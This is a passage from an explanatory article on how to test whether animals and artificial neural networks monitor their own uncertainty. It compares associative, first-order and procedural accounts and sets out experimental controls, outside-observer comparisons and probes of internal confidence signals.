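The argument from simplicity also depends on what is being tested. A general monitor is an economical explanation when one system declines sensibly in many unrelated tasks, but most artificial agents face only one. We also don't have to assume that such an agent learns from reward, because its developers designed it to. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out that "expect the lower hypothesis to be right" may be bad advice about very young children, and perhaps about chimpanzees. It is fairly good advice about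 a network trained by reward on a single task, because how good it is depends on what one already knows about the subject.

It is still only a rule about what to expect before seeing the evidence. The behavioural economic model shows that a subject can meet the two usual criteria without metacognition, and Smith and colleagues' argument does not weaken that result. But the model does not show that subjects who meet the criteria lack metacognition. An evaluator can reasonably require further evidence before reporting self-monitoring, but has no grounds for reporting its absence just because an associative model fits.

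### Carruthers: weak beliefs about the world

Subias and colleagues note that even where experiments have countered the associative explanations, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the remaining processes should be called metacognition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers is the main sceptic. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he agrees that associative accounts fail for primates but proposes a first-order account, in which the animal acts on weak or strong beliefs about the world without representing those beliefs as its own.

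Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, sets out an early version of such an explanation step by step. A monkey wants food, wants to avoid a timeout, and knows what each key does. If the screen is clearly dense, the monkey strongly believes that pressing the "dense" key will bring food, so it presses the key. If the screen is in between, the monkey weakly believes both that it is dense and that it is sparse, so it has a weak desire to press the key and a weak desire not to. Carruthers adds a "gatekeeping" mechanism. When two plans are nearly equal in strength, this mechanism stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and prompts it to do something else, such as gather information.

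Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is Prior*, object that the gatekeeper is itself metacognition, because it assesses whether the results of first-order thinking are good enough to act on and changes the animal's strategy if they are not. Comstock replies that the gatekeeper only compares strengths, much as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without being aware of it. Artificial networks make this reply more persuasive. A network that picks the highest of its scores for "left", "right" and "decline" also compares strengths and changes its behaviour when the first two are low. If that were enough for metacognition, every network with a working decline output would have it. But a comparison of strengths can still be monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense if it passes information about one process to a second process that controls the first,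 so the dispute is partly about how strictly to define metacognition.

In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) set a strict requirement that a metacognitive process be about another mental process, not merely control it. Attention, for instance, can pick out important sights and memories by their contents, without representing them as sights or memories. They do not require an animal to have the concept of a belief. Someone who sees a bear as a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about the bear without knowing that it is one. The thought is still about the bear, and a metacognitive state must likewise be about a mental state.

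One explanation is that declining reflects an assessment of risk, in which the animal imagines pressing each key, foresees a likely timeout, and finds the decline option more attractive. This fits the capuchins' tolerance of risk. Couchman and colleagues stress that capuchins readily used a "middle" key for medium densities but not an "uncertain" key. Yet when experimenters gave them six options, so that a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time instead of 50%, the capuchins began to decline sensibly. A game program would be doing something similar if it looked several moves ahead, found that neither answer was likely to earn much reward, and chose to decline.

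Carruthers and Williams also explain memory tests without self-monitoring. On their account, a monkey that still has an image of the sample expects to do well and takes the test, while one that has lost the image expects to do badly and declines. This requires the monkey to have a memory but not to monitor it. Animals that look into tubes have failed to answer a question about the world, such as where the food is, and that failure puts them in a state directed at the question. They need not represent their own ignorance. The account is also consistent with the finding that extra load on working memory disrupts declining, since Carruthers thinks that imagining the results of an action takes working memory.

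Some of the evidence comes from people. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. He therefore predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still decline trials sensibly but would judge their own confidence less well. Carruthers and Williams report an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues that tested this with autistic adults and a matched comparison group. The autistic adults did as well as the others on a task modelled on the monkey experiments, but less well at stating their confidence. In both groups, scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated. The reasoning behind a later study, which *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* describes as a "proof of concept", is that if people can do the monkeys' tasks without metacognition, the monkeys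 may be doing so too.

Carruthers and Williams concede that people may have two separate kinds of metacognition, one of them independent of any understanding of minds. The experiment also reveals little about how a network works. But it weakens the argument that, because people who make the same choices say they felt unsure, animals must be monitoring themselves. People can afterwards explain a choice by saying they felt unsure, even if the feeling played no part in it.

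### Proust: monitoring without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends procedural metacognition, in which feelings of knowing or doubt guide a subject's decisions even though the subject does not represent its mental states as mental states. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, traces these feelings to how the processing went, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how many rival answers came with it, rather than to the answer's content. Conceptual metacognition, by contrast, involves beliefs about oneself and one's abilities.

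In Proust's account, reinforcement still plays a role. Over time, the subject learns which features of its own processing go with success by comparing its confidence with its results. It has to learn how likely it is to succeed at this kind of task, how to adjust that expectation on each trial, and how sure it should be before it acts, given the rewards and penalties. Proust thinks a model like the behavioural economic one covers only part of the last step.

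In the experiments Proust cites, rats identified the main component of a mixture of odours and then waited several seconds for a reward. They could give up waiting and start a new trial. Even when the mixture was the same, they behaved differently after correct choices than after errors. The activity of about 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice was right. In another experiment, monkeys collected tokens and lost them all if they made an error. They could cash in their tokens before answering, but this led to a timeout. They cashed in more often when the trial was difficult and they had more to lose.

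This evidence rules out an account on which the animal reacts only to the average payoff of each physical stimulus. It counts less against the behavioural economic model, because the same mixture produces different percepts on different trials. The worked example also shows more errors on trials where the agent declines a given stimulus than on trials where it accepts it. The tokens could enter the model as another cue, as the length of the delay did, since a larger stake raises the expected loss from a doubtful answer. Even the neurons are hard to interpret. If every correct answer earns the same food, the expected reward for a percept rises and falls with the chance of being right, and only varying the reward can separate the two.

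Carruthers objects that procedural metacognition makes the idea of metacognition trivial, because if any process that predicts and corrects its own results counts, so does the control of a moving arm. Proust replies that metacognition, unlike automatic corrections of movement or perception, aims to gain or use information and works through conscious feelings that the subject can act on or ignore. Proust also suspects that Carruthers's questioning states are close to being metacognitive feelings, because something has to register the size of an information gap before an animal tries to fill it.

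An evaluator cannot check whether an artificial agent has conscious feelings, but can check, at least in principle, where the signal that leads it to decline a trial comes from. Suppose a recurrent network receives the same total evidence for "left" in two kinds of trial, but in one kind its activations swing between left and right before they settle. If it declines those trials more often, it is using something about its own processing besides the strength of its final belief. Carruthers's account would not predict this difference unless the swinging also weakened the belief.

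### What each view would grant a system that passes

Suppose a network declines more often on hard trials, is more accurate when it could have declined than when it was forced to answer, and, even among trials of the same difficulty, declines the ones it is likely to get wrong. All these writers could agree that its behaviour tracks its accuracy, but they would disagree about the other two claims.

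| View | Accuracy tracking | Private signal | Self-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefowiez and colleagues | yes | a hidden percept, but one that concerns the stimulus | no |
| Carruthers and Williams | yes | a weak belief or a sense of risk, both about the world | no |
| Proust | yes | yes, if it comes from the system's own processing | no |
| Smith and colleagues | yes | not from the decline curve alone | not from the decline curve alone |

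The private signal is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the percept in the associative account is also private. An observer who knows that a stimulus lies one unit from the boundary does not know where the percept fell on that trial, yet the percept predicts whether the answer will be wrong. Declines that track errors when all the public cues are equal can therefore come from a percept, a weak belief or a monitor of processing. Only the monitor clearly provides information about the system's own state. An evaluator who reports a private signal should say which of these the evidence supports.

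Evidence that a subject uses internal cues is needed even though researchers disagree about self-representation. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* notes that both procedural and conceptual metacognition require cues that come from within the subject. It also shows that such cues can be hard to classify, since a chimpanzee's wavering between two options is both a movement that observers can see and a sensation that only the chimpanzee has.

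## Controls that separate self-monitoring from learned avoidance

An agent that has learned to avoid certain stimuli can produce the same decline curve as one that monitors its own errors. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change something that affects only one of them, such as the task, the payoffs or the state of the agent's memory. Psychologists have tried several such changes on monkeys, and most also work on networks, though some become more informative and others pointless.

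### Delayed feedback and frozen weights

In most opt-out experiments, the animal gets food or a timeout right after each answer, so it can easily learn which stimuli lead to timeouts. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues withheld all feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that neither people nor monkeys could connect a reward or timeout with a particular stimulus. People and one of the two monkeys still declined trials adaptively.

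Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, also changed the task. People and monkeys did a series of uncertainty tasks so different that few cues from one could help with the next. Feedback came as a summary after each block, in a rearranged order. The monkeys still avoided the hardest trials. Couchman and colleagues argued that low-level associative learning could not explain this, and that the monkeys must have been monitoring their decisions.

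Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied with a simple reinforcement learning model that reproduces their main findings, along with several other results that researchers had cited as evidence against associative accounts. Delayed feedback makes it harder to learn which response led to which outcome, but a learner can still do so given enough trials.

Giving feedback only as block totals slows learned avoidance but may not prevent it. Suppose the payoffs are as before (1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.2 for declining), with half the trials easy (95% correct) and half hard (55% correct). Answering a hard trial earns 0.1 on average, so declining is better by 0.1. With immediate feedback, that advantage is twice its standard error after about 400 answered hard trials. If the learner instead sees only the total for a block of four trials and credits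 it to every response in the block, the other three trials add noise. Reaching the same threshold then takes about 2,200 answered hard trials and as many declined ones. That is a lot for a monkey, but a network may train on millions of trials.

Delaying the reward during a network's training slows learned avoidance but does not prevent it. Freezing the weights before the test is a much stronger control because it stops all learning from the test, but it does not remove avoidance the network learned in training.

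An evaluator can also leave the hardest stimuli out of all training that involves the decline option. According to Le Pelley, the monkeys had seen the hardest trials only with deferred feedback, but a network need not have seen them at all. If the network declines these stimuli the first time it sees them, it cannot be relying on past outcomes for those stimuli. It could still be extrapolating from easier ones, having learned that declining brings better results as the dots become less coherent.

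### New stimuli and new tasks

Extrapolation is harder when the new stimuli have nothing in common with the old ones, but the monkeys that bet on their answers coped with such a change. An Emory University thesis, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory task*, also describes moving the decline option from perceptual tests to a memory test, where nothing in the test display can show whether the monkey remembers the sample. In the last experiment, the monkeys had to choose whether to decline before the test appeared, and their use of the option still varied with difficulty. The thesis presents this as provisional evidence that the monkeys may use a private cue, such as uncertainty, across different kinds of task.

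For a network, the evaluator needs at least three primary tasks that share the same decline output, such as judging the direction of dots, comparing two tones and recognising a remembered picture. The network learns all three, but during training it can decline only in the first two. The evaluator then freezes the weights and offers the option in the picture task. With only two tasks, the network might learn that one of them never allows declining and fail the test for that reason, even if it can monitor itself. The evaluator reports how well declines separate correct answers from errors in the new task at a fixed difficulty, because a visible cue such as blur can transfer between tasks just as well as a private signal can.

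Subias and colleagues suggest making animals switch between tasks within a session to see whether they apply one flexible strategy to every task. Networks can also switch between tasks if an extra input tells them which task is current.

Successful transfer rules out learned links between particular stimuli and declining, but it does little to rule out response competition in a network. Weak evidence lowers the scores for both answers in any task that uses the same outputs, so a network could pass the transfer test through response competition alone.

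### Declining before the test

Having the subject choose whether to take a test before seeing it, as Hampton (2001) did with monkeys, is meant to keep that choice from competing with the test responses. Subias and colleagues list successes by apes, macaques and even capuchins when the judgement comes before or after the test, not during it.

Even when the choice is split into two steps, a network that has watched the dots can settle on "left" before it decides whether to accept the trial. The two answers may then compete inside the network, with only the result reaching the accept-or-decline step. The evaluator can make this less likely by hiding which action will express the answer until the agent accepts. A red and a green target then appear on random sides, and the agent must choose red for leftward motion and green for rightward. The agent therefore has no left or right action to prepare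 while it decides whether to accept.

If the agent still declines the right trials, competition between actions doesn't explain its choices. Competition between beliefs could still explain them, since the agent must hold some information about the direction of the dots, and that information may be weak.

### Trials with nothing to remember

Hampton's monkeys declined most tests for which they had seen no sample. Repeating this experiment with a network requires care because a blank screen is a cue that any observer can see, and may be unlike anything in the training data. A network can give an unfamiliar input low scores for every answer or a high score for one.

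A better version replaces the sample with an ordinary picture that is irrelevant to the test that follows, so the trial looks normal until the test options appear. An agent that has to choose before then cannot know that its memory is useless, and it should accept as usual. The irrelevant picture therefore suits tests in which the decline option appears with the answers, while the blank suits tests in which the agent chooses before seeing them. Neither control does everything that Hampton's was meant to do.

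These trials also check the scoring. With no useful input, the agent's answers are right only by luck, so it should decline equally often whether its answer is right or wrong. If it doesn't, information about the correct answer is reaching it, perhaps through the order of the trials.

### Payoffs that change from trial to trial

In its simplest form, learned avoidance is a fixed list of stimuli to avoid. An agent with such a list would decline the same trials regardless of the value of declining, *D*, while an agent with a graded estimate of its chances of success should decline more often as *D* rises. Testing this requires a network trained with *D* as an input. The evaluator should reserve some values of *D*, and some pairings of *D* with difficulty, for the test.

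Suppose the noisy-percept agent from the discussion of associative accounts earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. As *D*, the payoff for declining, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 60, 70, 80 and 90%, respectively. For stimuli one unit from the category boundary, it should therefore decline 12, 25, 40 and 60% of trials. An agent that declines a fixed list of stimuli would stay at 12%.

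That agent passes even though it has no monitor. Changing the payoffs shows that the agent declines based on graded information, which it weighs against what is at stake, but not whether that information is about the stimulus or about the agent itself.

An evaluator can also use payoffs to test for response competition, as the tube experiments with apes and macaques did with better food. With a network, the evaluator can double all three payoffs. The threshold stays at (0.4 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.6, so an agent that decides by its chance of being right should decline as often as before. If larger stakes raise the scores for answering, the agent will decline less often.

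One control from animal studies is uninformative for a network that maximises reward. Critics worried that monkeys were declining trials because declining itself earned food, so Smith and colleagues point to experiments in which it earned nothing. If all trials take the same time, however, the network's best policy depends only on the differences between payoffs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and declining 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.8, −1.2 and 0. Declining now earns nothing, but the best policy is still to decline when the chance of being correct is below 0.6.

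### A response for "middle"

If declining a trial is only a learned response to stimuli in the middle of a range, a subject that can learn another response to those stimuli should also be able to learn to decline. In *The psychological organization of "uncertainty" responses and "middle" responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchins a sparse-dense task with a third key. In one version it was an "uncertain" key that declined the trial, and in the other it was a "middle" key that was the correct answer for medium densities. The capuchins readily used the "middle" key but not the "uncertain" one.

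The result is evidence against the view that declining is just a third category, though weaker evidence if capuchins simply tolerate risk. It shows that a monkey can use one of the two responses without the other, but not what the uncertain response depends on in the monkeys that do use it.

A network trained by reward will probably learn both responses, so comparing how easily it learns them is not very informative. A more useful test gives one network four outputs: sparse, middle, dense and decline. Errors then cluster at the boundary between sparse and middle and the boundary between middle and dense. A network that has learned to decline in the middle of the range will decline most at the centre, where it is now usually right. A network whose declines follow its errors will decline most near the two boundaries and less between them. This second pattern rules out the possibility that the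 network uses decline as a label for medium stimuli, but a network without any monitor could also produce it by declining whenever a percept falls close to either boundary.

### The confidence illusion

In a study by Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon, high contrast made monkeys more confident but no more accurate. The argument for treating this mistake as evidence of metacognition is that if the monkeys' bets simply expressed how strong their memory was, anything that left memory unchanged should have left the bets unchanged too. Subias and colleagues interpret the illusion as a case in which a monkey knows the answer but behaves as if it did not, or the reverse, because it judges from indirect cues.

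They also point out that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own performance, so using such cues doesn't prove that a subject lacks metacognition. The cues do make the test harder to interpret, because a monkey that has often been rewarded on clear images could have learned to bet high on them.

An evaluator can test a network for this illusion by varying contrast, size or brightness, keeping the changes that don't affect accuracy when the network is forced to answer, and measuring whether they affect how often it declines. The evaluator can then search the training data for a link between that feature and reward. If high-contrast images were easier in training, learned avoidance explains the illusion. If the evaluator made contrast irrelevant from the start and the illusion still appears, something other than reward history separates confidence from accuracy, though it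 might only be a quirk in how the network scales its activations. The absence of the illusion doesn't count against a network.

### Damage with the input held fixed

*With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* (Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues, 2010) describes a control that disrupts brain activity, whereas most of the controls so far change something an onlooker could see. A rhesus monkey did a memory task in which pictures appeared to one side of its view, so that one half of the brain processed them first. The researchers disrupted activity in that half with a magnetic pulse. The monkey recognised fewer pictures and used the "uncertain" response more often than in control conditions. The picture itself could not have signalled when to decline, but this was a single monkey, and an animal may feel or hear the pulse.

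With a network, the evaluator can do this thousands of times without side effects of that kind. After the agent sees the sample, the evaluator saves the agent's state, adds random noise to the activations that carry the memory, and lets the trial continue. The evaluator measures how much accuracy has dropped by running copies of the damaged agent that have to answer, then increases the noise in steps to see whether the agent declines more often as its accuracy falls.

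The result depends on the kind of damage. In the table below, the stimulus lies one unit from the boundary, and extra noise enters the percept after the agent has seen the stimulus. One agent keeps declining within 0.25 units of the boundary, as it did before the damage. The other widens this band to match the noise, so that it still declines whenever its chance of being right is below 60%.

| Total noise | Accuracy when forced to answer | Declines with a fixed band | Declines with an adjusted band |
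|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damage) | 84% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 69% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 63% | 6% | 19% |

The agent with the fixed band declines less often as noise makes it less accurate, because the noise scatters its percepts away from the boundary. Jozefowiez and colleagues ran into the same problem when they modelled forgetting as growing noise. An agent that declines more often under this noise must therefore be using something besides its percept's distance from the boundary. This is one of the few results that would count against the simplest version of the associative account.

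If the evaluator instead halves the remembered value, the agent with the fixed band declines 24% of these trials rather than 12%, yet its forced accuracy stays at 84%, because halving a number does not change its sign. The agent declines more often only because the remembered value is smaller, although it can look as if it is responding to the damage. Switching off some of the memory units may have much the same effect, so the evaluator should also use added noise and report forced accuracy for both.

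Even adding noise can give misleading results, because it may put the network in a state it never reached in training, and the network may decline whenever its state is unusual. As a control, similar to a pulse to the wrong side of the brain, the evaluator adds equally strong noise to activations that the primary task does not need. Accuracy and the decline rate should both hold steady. If the decline rate rises anyway, the network is responding to the unusual state rather than to damage to its memory.

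Damage can also impair the judgement about an answer while sparing the answer itself. Subias and colleagues describe studies in which impairing part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex separated their memory or perception from their judgements about it. In one of these studies, *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, all four monkeys had first shown that their waiting times tracked their accuracy in both a perceptual and a memory task. The equivalent test in a network would be to find activations whose removal leaves accuracy on forced trials unchanged but makes declines random. Cutting the decline output itself does not count, because that only prevents the agent from declining. The damage has to be upstream of that output, and the agent has to keep declining at roughly its old rate. More selective edits are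 possible once a probe has found a candidate signal.

If a network passes both kinds of damage test, whether it declines depends on the state of its memory and on a process separable from its answers. Carruthers could still call that memory state a weak belief about the stimulus, but he would have to explain why the network declines more often when noise is added that leaves the belief's average strength unchanged.

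### An outside observer

Hampton's distinction between private and public mechanisms suggests a direct test of what *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) calls privileged access, which is to find out whether somebody else could do as well. An evaluator can do this by training a second network, the observer, to predict the agent's errors from the outside:

1. Freeze the agent, make it answer a large set of stimuli, and record which answers are wrong.
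2. Train the observer on the same stimuli to predict those errors. Let it also see any behaviour that an onlooker could see, such as the answer and the response time.
3. Give both networks new stimuli, including kinds that the observer did not train on.
4. Compare how well the observer's predictions and the agent's declines separate the agent's correct answers from its errors.
5. Check whether the declines add anything to the observer's predictions.

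The last step matters most, because an agent can do worse than the observer overall and still have information that the observer lacks. Suppose the observer gives each of 1,000 new trials a 30% chance of error. The agent declines 200 of them, on which it would have been wrong 90 times (45%), and gets 210 of the other 800 wrong (26%). The agent's declines therefore separate trials that the observer rates the same, and the 19-point gap in error rates is nearly five times its standard error.

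Ackerman similarly corrected for two cues chosen by hand, the length and topic of questions. A trained observer is harder to outperform because it can find cues that nobody thought of.

Engineers have built such observers for years to make vision systems safer. *Introspective Perception* (2016) predicts a vision system's failures from the input image alone, because judging an image's difficulty may be feasible even when interpreting the image correctly is not. Despite the title, the method ignores the system's internal states, so it is a public mechanism in Hampton's sense. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) mentions an argument that raw sensor data predict failures better than a classifier's uncertainty does. If so, most of the useful information about errors is public.

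### Matching the observer to the agent

Almost any agent looks introspective when compared with a weak observer. Figures from *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) illustrate the danger. VGGT is a network that works out camera positions and three-dimensional shape from photographs. On 903 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs, it placed the cameras badly wrong 35% of the time. Its own confidence separated good pairs from bad ones with an area under the curve of 0.80. Image sharpness scored 0.58, and simple classifiers that read VGGT's early layers, which process each photograph separately, never exceeded 0.65.

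A pair is hard mostly because of how the two photographs relate, and neither of these predictors compares the photographs the way VGGT does, so their performance does not show that VGGT has private information about its failures. For a fair test, the observer would need enough capacity to make that comparison. Srinivasan and Nordström also ran a different network, π³, on the same pairs. It failed about as often as VGGT, and both networks failed or both succeeded on 81% of pairs. If their failures were unrelated, that figure would be about 55%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the photographs, and a capable observer could learn to recognize it.

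The agent and the observer need matched training data for the same reason. An agent that learned from ten million trials has had far more chances to learn cues to difficulty than an observer trained on ten thousand examples of the agent's errors. The simplest fair observer is a network of the same design that learns the same primary task from different starting weights, and then trains on the agent's errors for as many trials as the agent spent learning to decline. The evaluator should plot the observer's score against the amount of training, because a score that is still rising at the end means the comparison stopped too early.

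An observer can also be too good for the comparison to be useful. A frozen network that uses no random numbers always responds to the same input in the same way, so an observer with enough capacity and data could learn to reproduce its decline output exactly. No such network can outperform the best possible observer, and requiring it to would rule out self-monitoring in every deterministic network by definition.

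A test for self-monitoring should compare the system with an outside observer that uses no more computation than the system does. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. As an example of what this excludes, they describe a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that somebody else used on them, and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and causally linked to the person's state, but anyone in the room could have made it. In their experiment, language models tried to tell whether a setting called temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, had been high or low when they wrote a sentence. The models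 did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models, and no better than chance on either.

By contrast, according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a language model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. Limiting the observing model's size and training makes such a comparison meaningful, but it also makes "private" a matter of degree, because an observer ten times larger may detect a signal that a small one misses. A report should therefore state the observer's size and training along with the result.

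Random damage solves part of this problem. If the evaluator adds different noise to the agent's memory each time the same stimulus appears, an observer given only the stimulus, however large, cannot predict which runs went badly. Any link between declining and errors across those runs must therefore come from inside the agent, though this control does not show whether it comes from a monitor or just from a damaged percept.

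Earlier studies asked language models to predict labels computed from their own activations and treated success as introspection, without checking whether an observer that saw only the input could do as well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added this control. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent words before the network processes them in context, and these classifiers did as well as the models or better. In one task, the labels described how strongly a model held a belief when the prompt contradicted what it had learned. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to define one of the tasks, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common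 label. The researchers also re-tested the claim that models can detect when somebody has altered their activations. The models often reported an alteration when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a topic, which suggests that they were detecting anything unusual rather than altered activations specifically.

### Which control bears on which explanation

The table assumes that the agent passes each test and that its declines track its errors. "Possible" means the explanation could still account for the result on its own.

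| Control | Learning during the test | Avoidance of particular stimuli | Public cue to difficulty | Response competition | Noisy percept or weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred feedback | less likely | less likely | possible | possible | possible |
| Frozen weights | ruled out | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| New stimuli, same task | less likely | less likely | possible | possible | possible |
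| New task | less likely | ruled out | less likely | possible | possible |
| Declining before the test | possible | possible | possible | ruled out | possible |
| Needed input removed | possible | less likely | possible | possible | possible |
| Changing payoffs | possible | less likely | possible | less likely | possible |
| "Middle" response added | possible | less likely | possible | possible | possible |
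| Confidence illusion | possible | possible | possible | possible | less likely |
| Noise added to memory, input fixed | possible | ruled out | ruled out | possible | less likely |
| Matched outside observer | possible | less likely | less likely | possible | possible |

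## Reading confidence from outputs and internal activations

The tests described so far infer from an agent's choices what may have produced them. If the agent is a neural network, an evaluator can also examine its internals. Some networks output a number that looks like confidence, and an evaluator may be able to extract one from the activations of others. In either case, finding a number that correlates with errors is much easier than showing that the system uses it.

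### Signals that systems already produce

An image classifier computes a score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. The formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0.1 for dog become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. An engineer can use the highest probability as a measure of confidence. Another common measure is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely.

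Doubling all three scores would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to 0.86, but the answer would still be "cat". A program that outputs only the top category therefore behaves the same at both levels of confidence. The engineer can read the probability, but the program does not use it.

A game engine's value estimate comes from training on finished games. Training shifts the estimate for each position towards the result of the game it came from, so the estimate approaches the share of such games that the program wins. An estimate of 50% can mean that the position is balanced and the program judges it well. KataGo's search uses the estimate to compare moves, which requires no information about how reliable the estimate is.

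The network that Song and colleagues trained on moving dots came with a signal that is even more clearly unused. During training, a second network, called the value network, took the first network's activations as input and predicted the reward still to come. In the simplest version of the task, a correct answer earned 1 and an error 0, so the predicted reward was an estimate of the chance of being right, and it varied with the difficulty of the motion as confidence should. Training strengthened actions that earned more than predicted. After training, the first network chose its actions alone, so deleting the value network would not have changed its choices.

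Measuring disagreement within an ensemble requires several networks. Suppose five separately trained networks classify the same photograph. If all five give "cat" a probability of 0.6, their outputs all indicate that the picture is ambiguous. If three give it 0.9 and two give it 0.15, the average is still 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.37 instead of 0, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the picture. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) lists this kind of variance among the signals researchers have proposed for deciding when a robot should hand control to an expert. In such a robot, the system of five networks and a handover rule uses the disagreement, although no single network contains it.

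### Networks trained to give confidence

Designers can also train a network to estimate its own chance of being right. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, gave an image classifier two outputs computed from the same layer of activations. The first was the image's category. They trained the second to be 1 when the category was right and 0 when it was wrong, so after training it approximated the probability of a correct answer. The images were handwritten digits or photographs of ten kinds of object, with varying contrast and visual noise.

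Another set of networks, trained by reward alone, judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right and could opt out for a smaller, certain reward. Webb and colleagues set that reward to the network's recent accuracy on the trials it answered, up to a maximum of 0.75. This kept the networks from opting out of every trial early in training.

Both kinds of network developed the confidence illusion that Ferrigno and colleagues found in monkeys. They were more confident, or opted out less, when contrast and noise were both high than when both were low, although they were equally accurate in both cases. Webb and colleagues traced the illusion to the training images. The gap in confidence was 0.05 when both contrast and noise varied in training. It grew to 0.27 when only contrast varied, so that contrast alone determined how hard an image was. The illusion reversed when only noise varied, and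 disappeared when the ratio of contrast to noise was constant. The confidence output was partly a reaction to visible features that had accompanied errors in training, so it was partly a public cue.

The illusion is not necessarily irrational, since Webb and colleagues found that an ideal observer with the same experience of images would show it too. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) shows that an ideal reasoner's confidence also depends heavily on the evidence for the chosen answer if the reasoner is considering many alternatives.

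Webb and colleagues also examined how networks that told two digits apart computed their confidence. Two directions accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the layer that fed both the answer and confidence outputs. Position along the first predicted the network's answer, with images of one digit at one end and images of the other at the opposite end. Position along the second predicted the confidence output and was roughly the distance from the middle of the first, so confidence mostly reflected how strongly the evidence favored either digit.

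These networks therefore have an internal signal of likely error, but it is much the same quantity as in the behavioural economic model, the distance of a percept from a category boundary. Carruthers could call it a weak or strong belief about the digit. A defender of self-representation could reply that the output is about the network's own answer because training rewarded it for matching that answer. Examining the activations cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same description of them.

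### Training a probe to predict failure

Most systems have no confidence output, but their activations may still contain the information. A probe is a small model that an evaluator trains to extract it:

1. Freeze the system and run it many times on many tasks.
2. Record the activations of one layer at a fixed point in each run, such as the tenth step.
3. Label each run by whether the system went on to fail.
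4. Train a simple classifier to predict these labels from the activations.
5. Test the classifier on tasks that it did not train on, and report the area under the curve.

The usual classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of failure. The weights define a direction, and the predicted probability rises as the activations move along it.

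The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might compute confidence itself. Suppose a network represents only the signed evidence for its answer, strongly negative for "left" and strongly positive for "right". Both extremes mean high confidence, so a linear classifier can't recover confidence from that number. A more powerful classifier could learn to ignore the sign, but it would then be computing a confidence signal that the network doesn't represent. Song and colleagues' value network did something like this when it turned accumulated evidence into predicted reward.

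A probe's failure to find a signal also needs interpreting. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer hidden machines that had a few internal states, so the correct state was known at every step. One machine tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. A network trained on the right answers could represent this perfectly, but a probe on the same kind of network did no better than chance after weak reward training. An evaluator who finds no failure signal can run the same check by training a copy of the system to predict its own failures. If the copy succeeds, the design could have held the signal, but the original training did not put it there in a form the probe could detect.

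### What to compare a probe with

A probe's score means little on its own, so the evaluator should repeat the procedure with each of the substitutes below and see whether the score drops.

| Substitute | What an equally good score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raw input instead of activations | Anyone who saw the input could predict the failures |
| Activations of an untrained network of the same design | The design passes on information about the input, and training added nothing |
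| Failure labels shuffled among the runs | The test is faulty, for example because test data leaked into training |
| The most common outcome, guessed every time | The probe has learned only how often the system fails |
| Each task's overall failure rate | The probe recognises hard tasks, not failing runs |

A simple classifier on pixels can hardly recognise anything, so it is too easy to beat as the raw-input comparison. The evaluator should add a trained outside observer of the kind described earlier. The untrained network is worth including because random weights scramble the information about a picture without destroying it, and a probe can sometimes recover enough to tell a cluttered scene from a tidy one.

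Always guessing the most common outcome can give high accuracy. If a system succeeds on 80% of its runs, predicting success every time is 80% accurate. Allchin therefore uses that accuracy as a baseline and reports how much of the gap between it and perfect accuracy a probe closes, (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline). A probe with 85% accuracy would close (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or a quarter of the gap.

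### Hard tasks and failing runs

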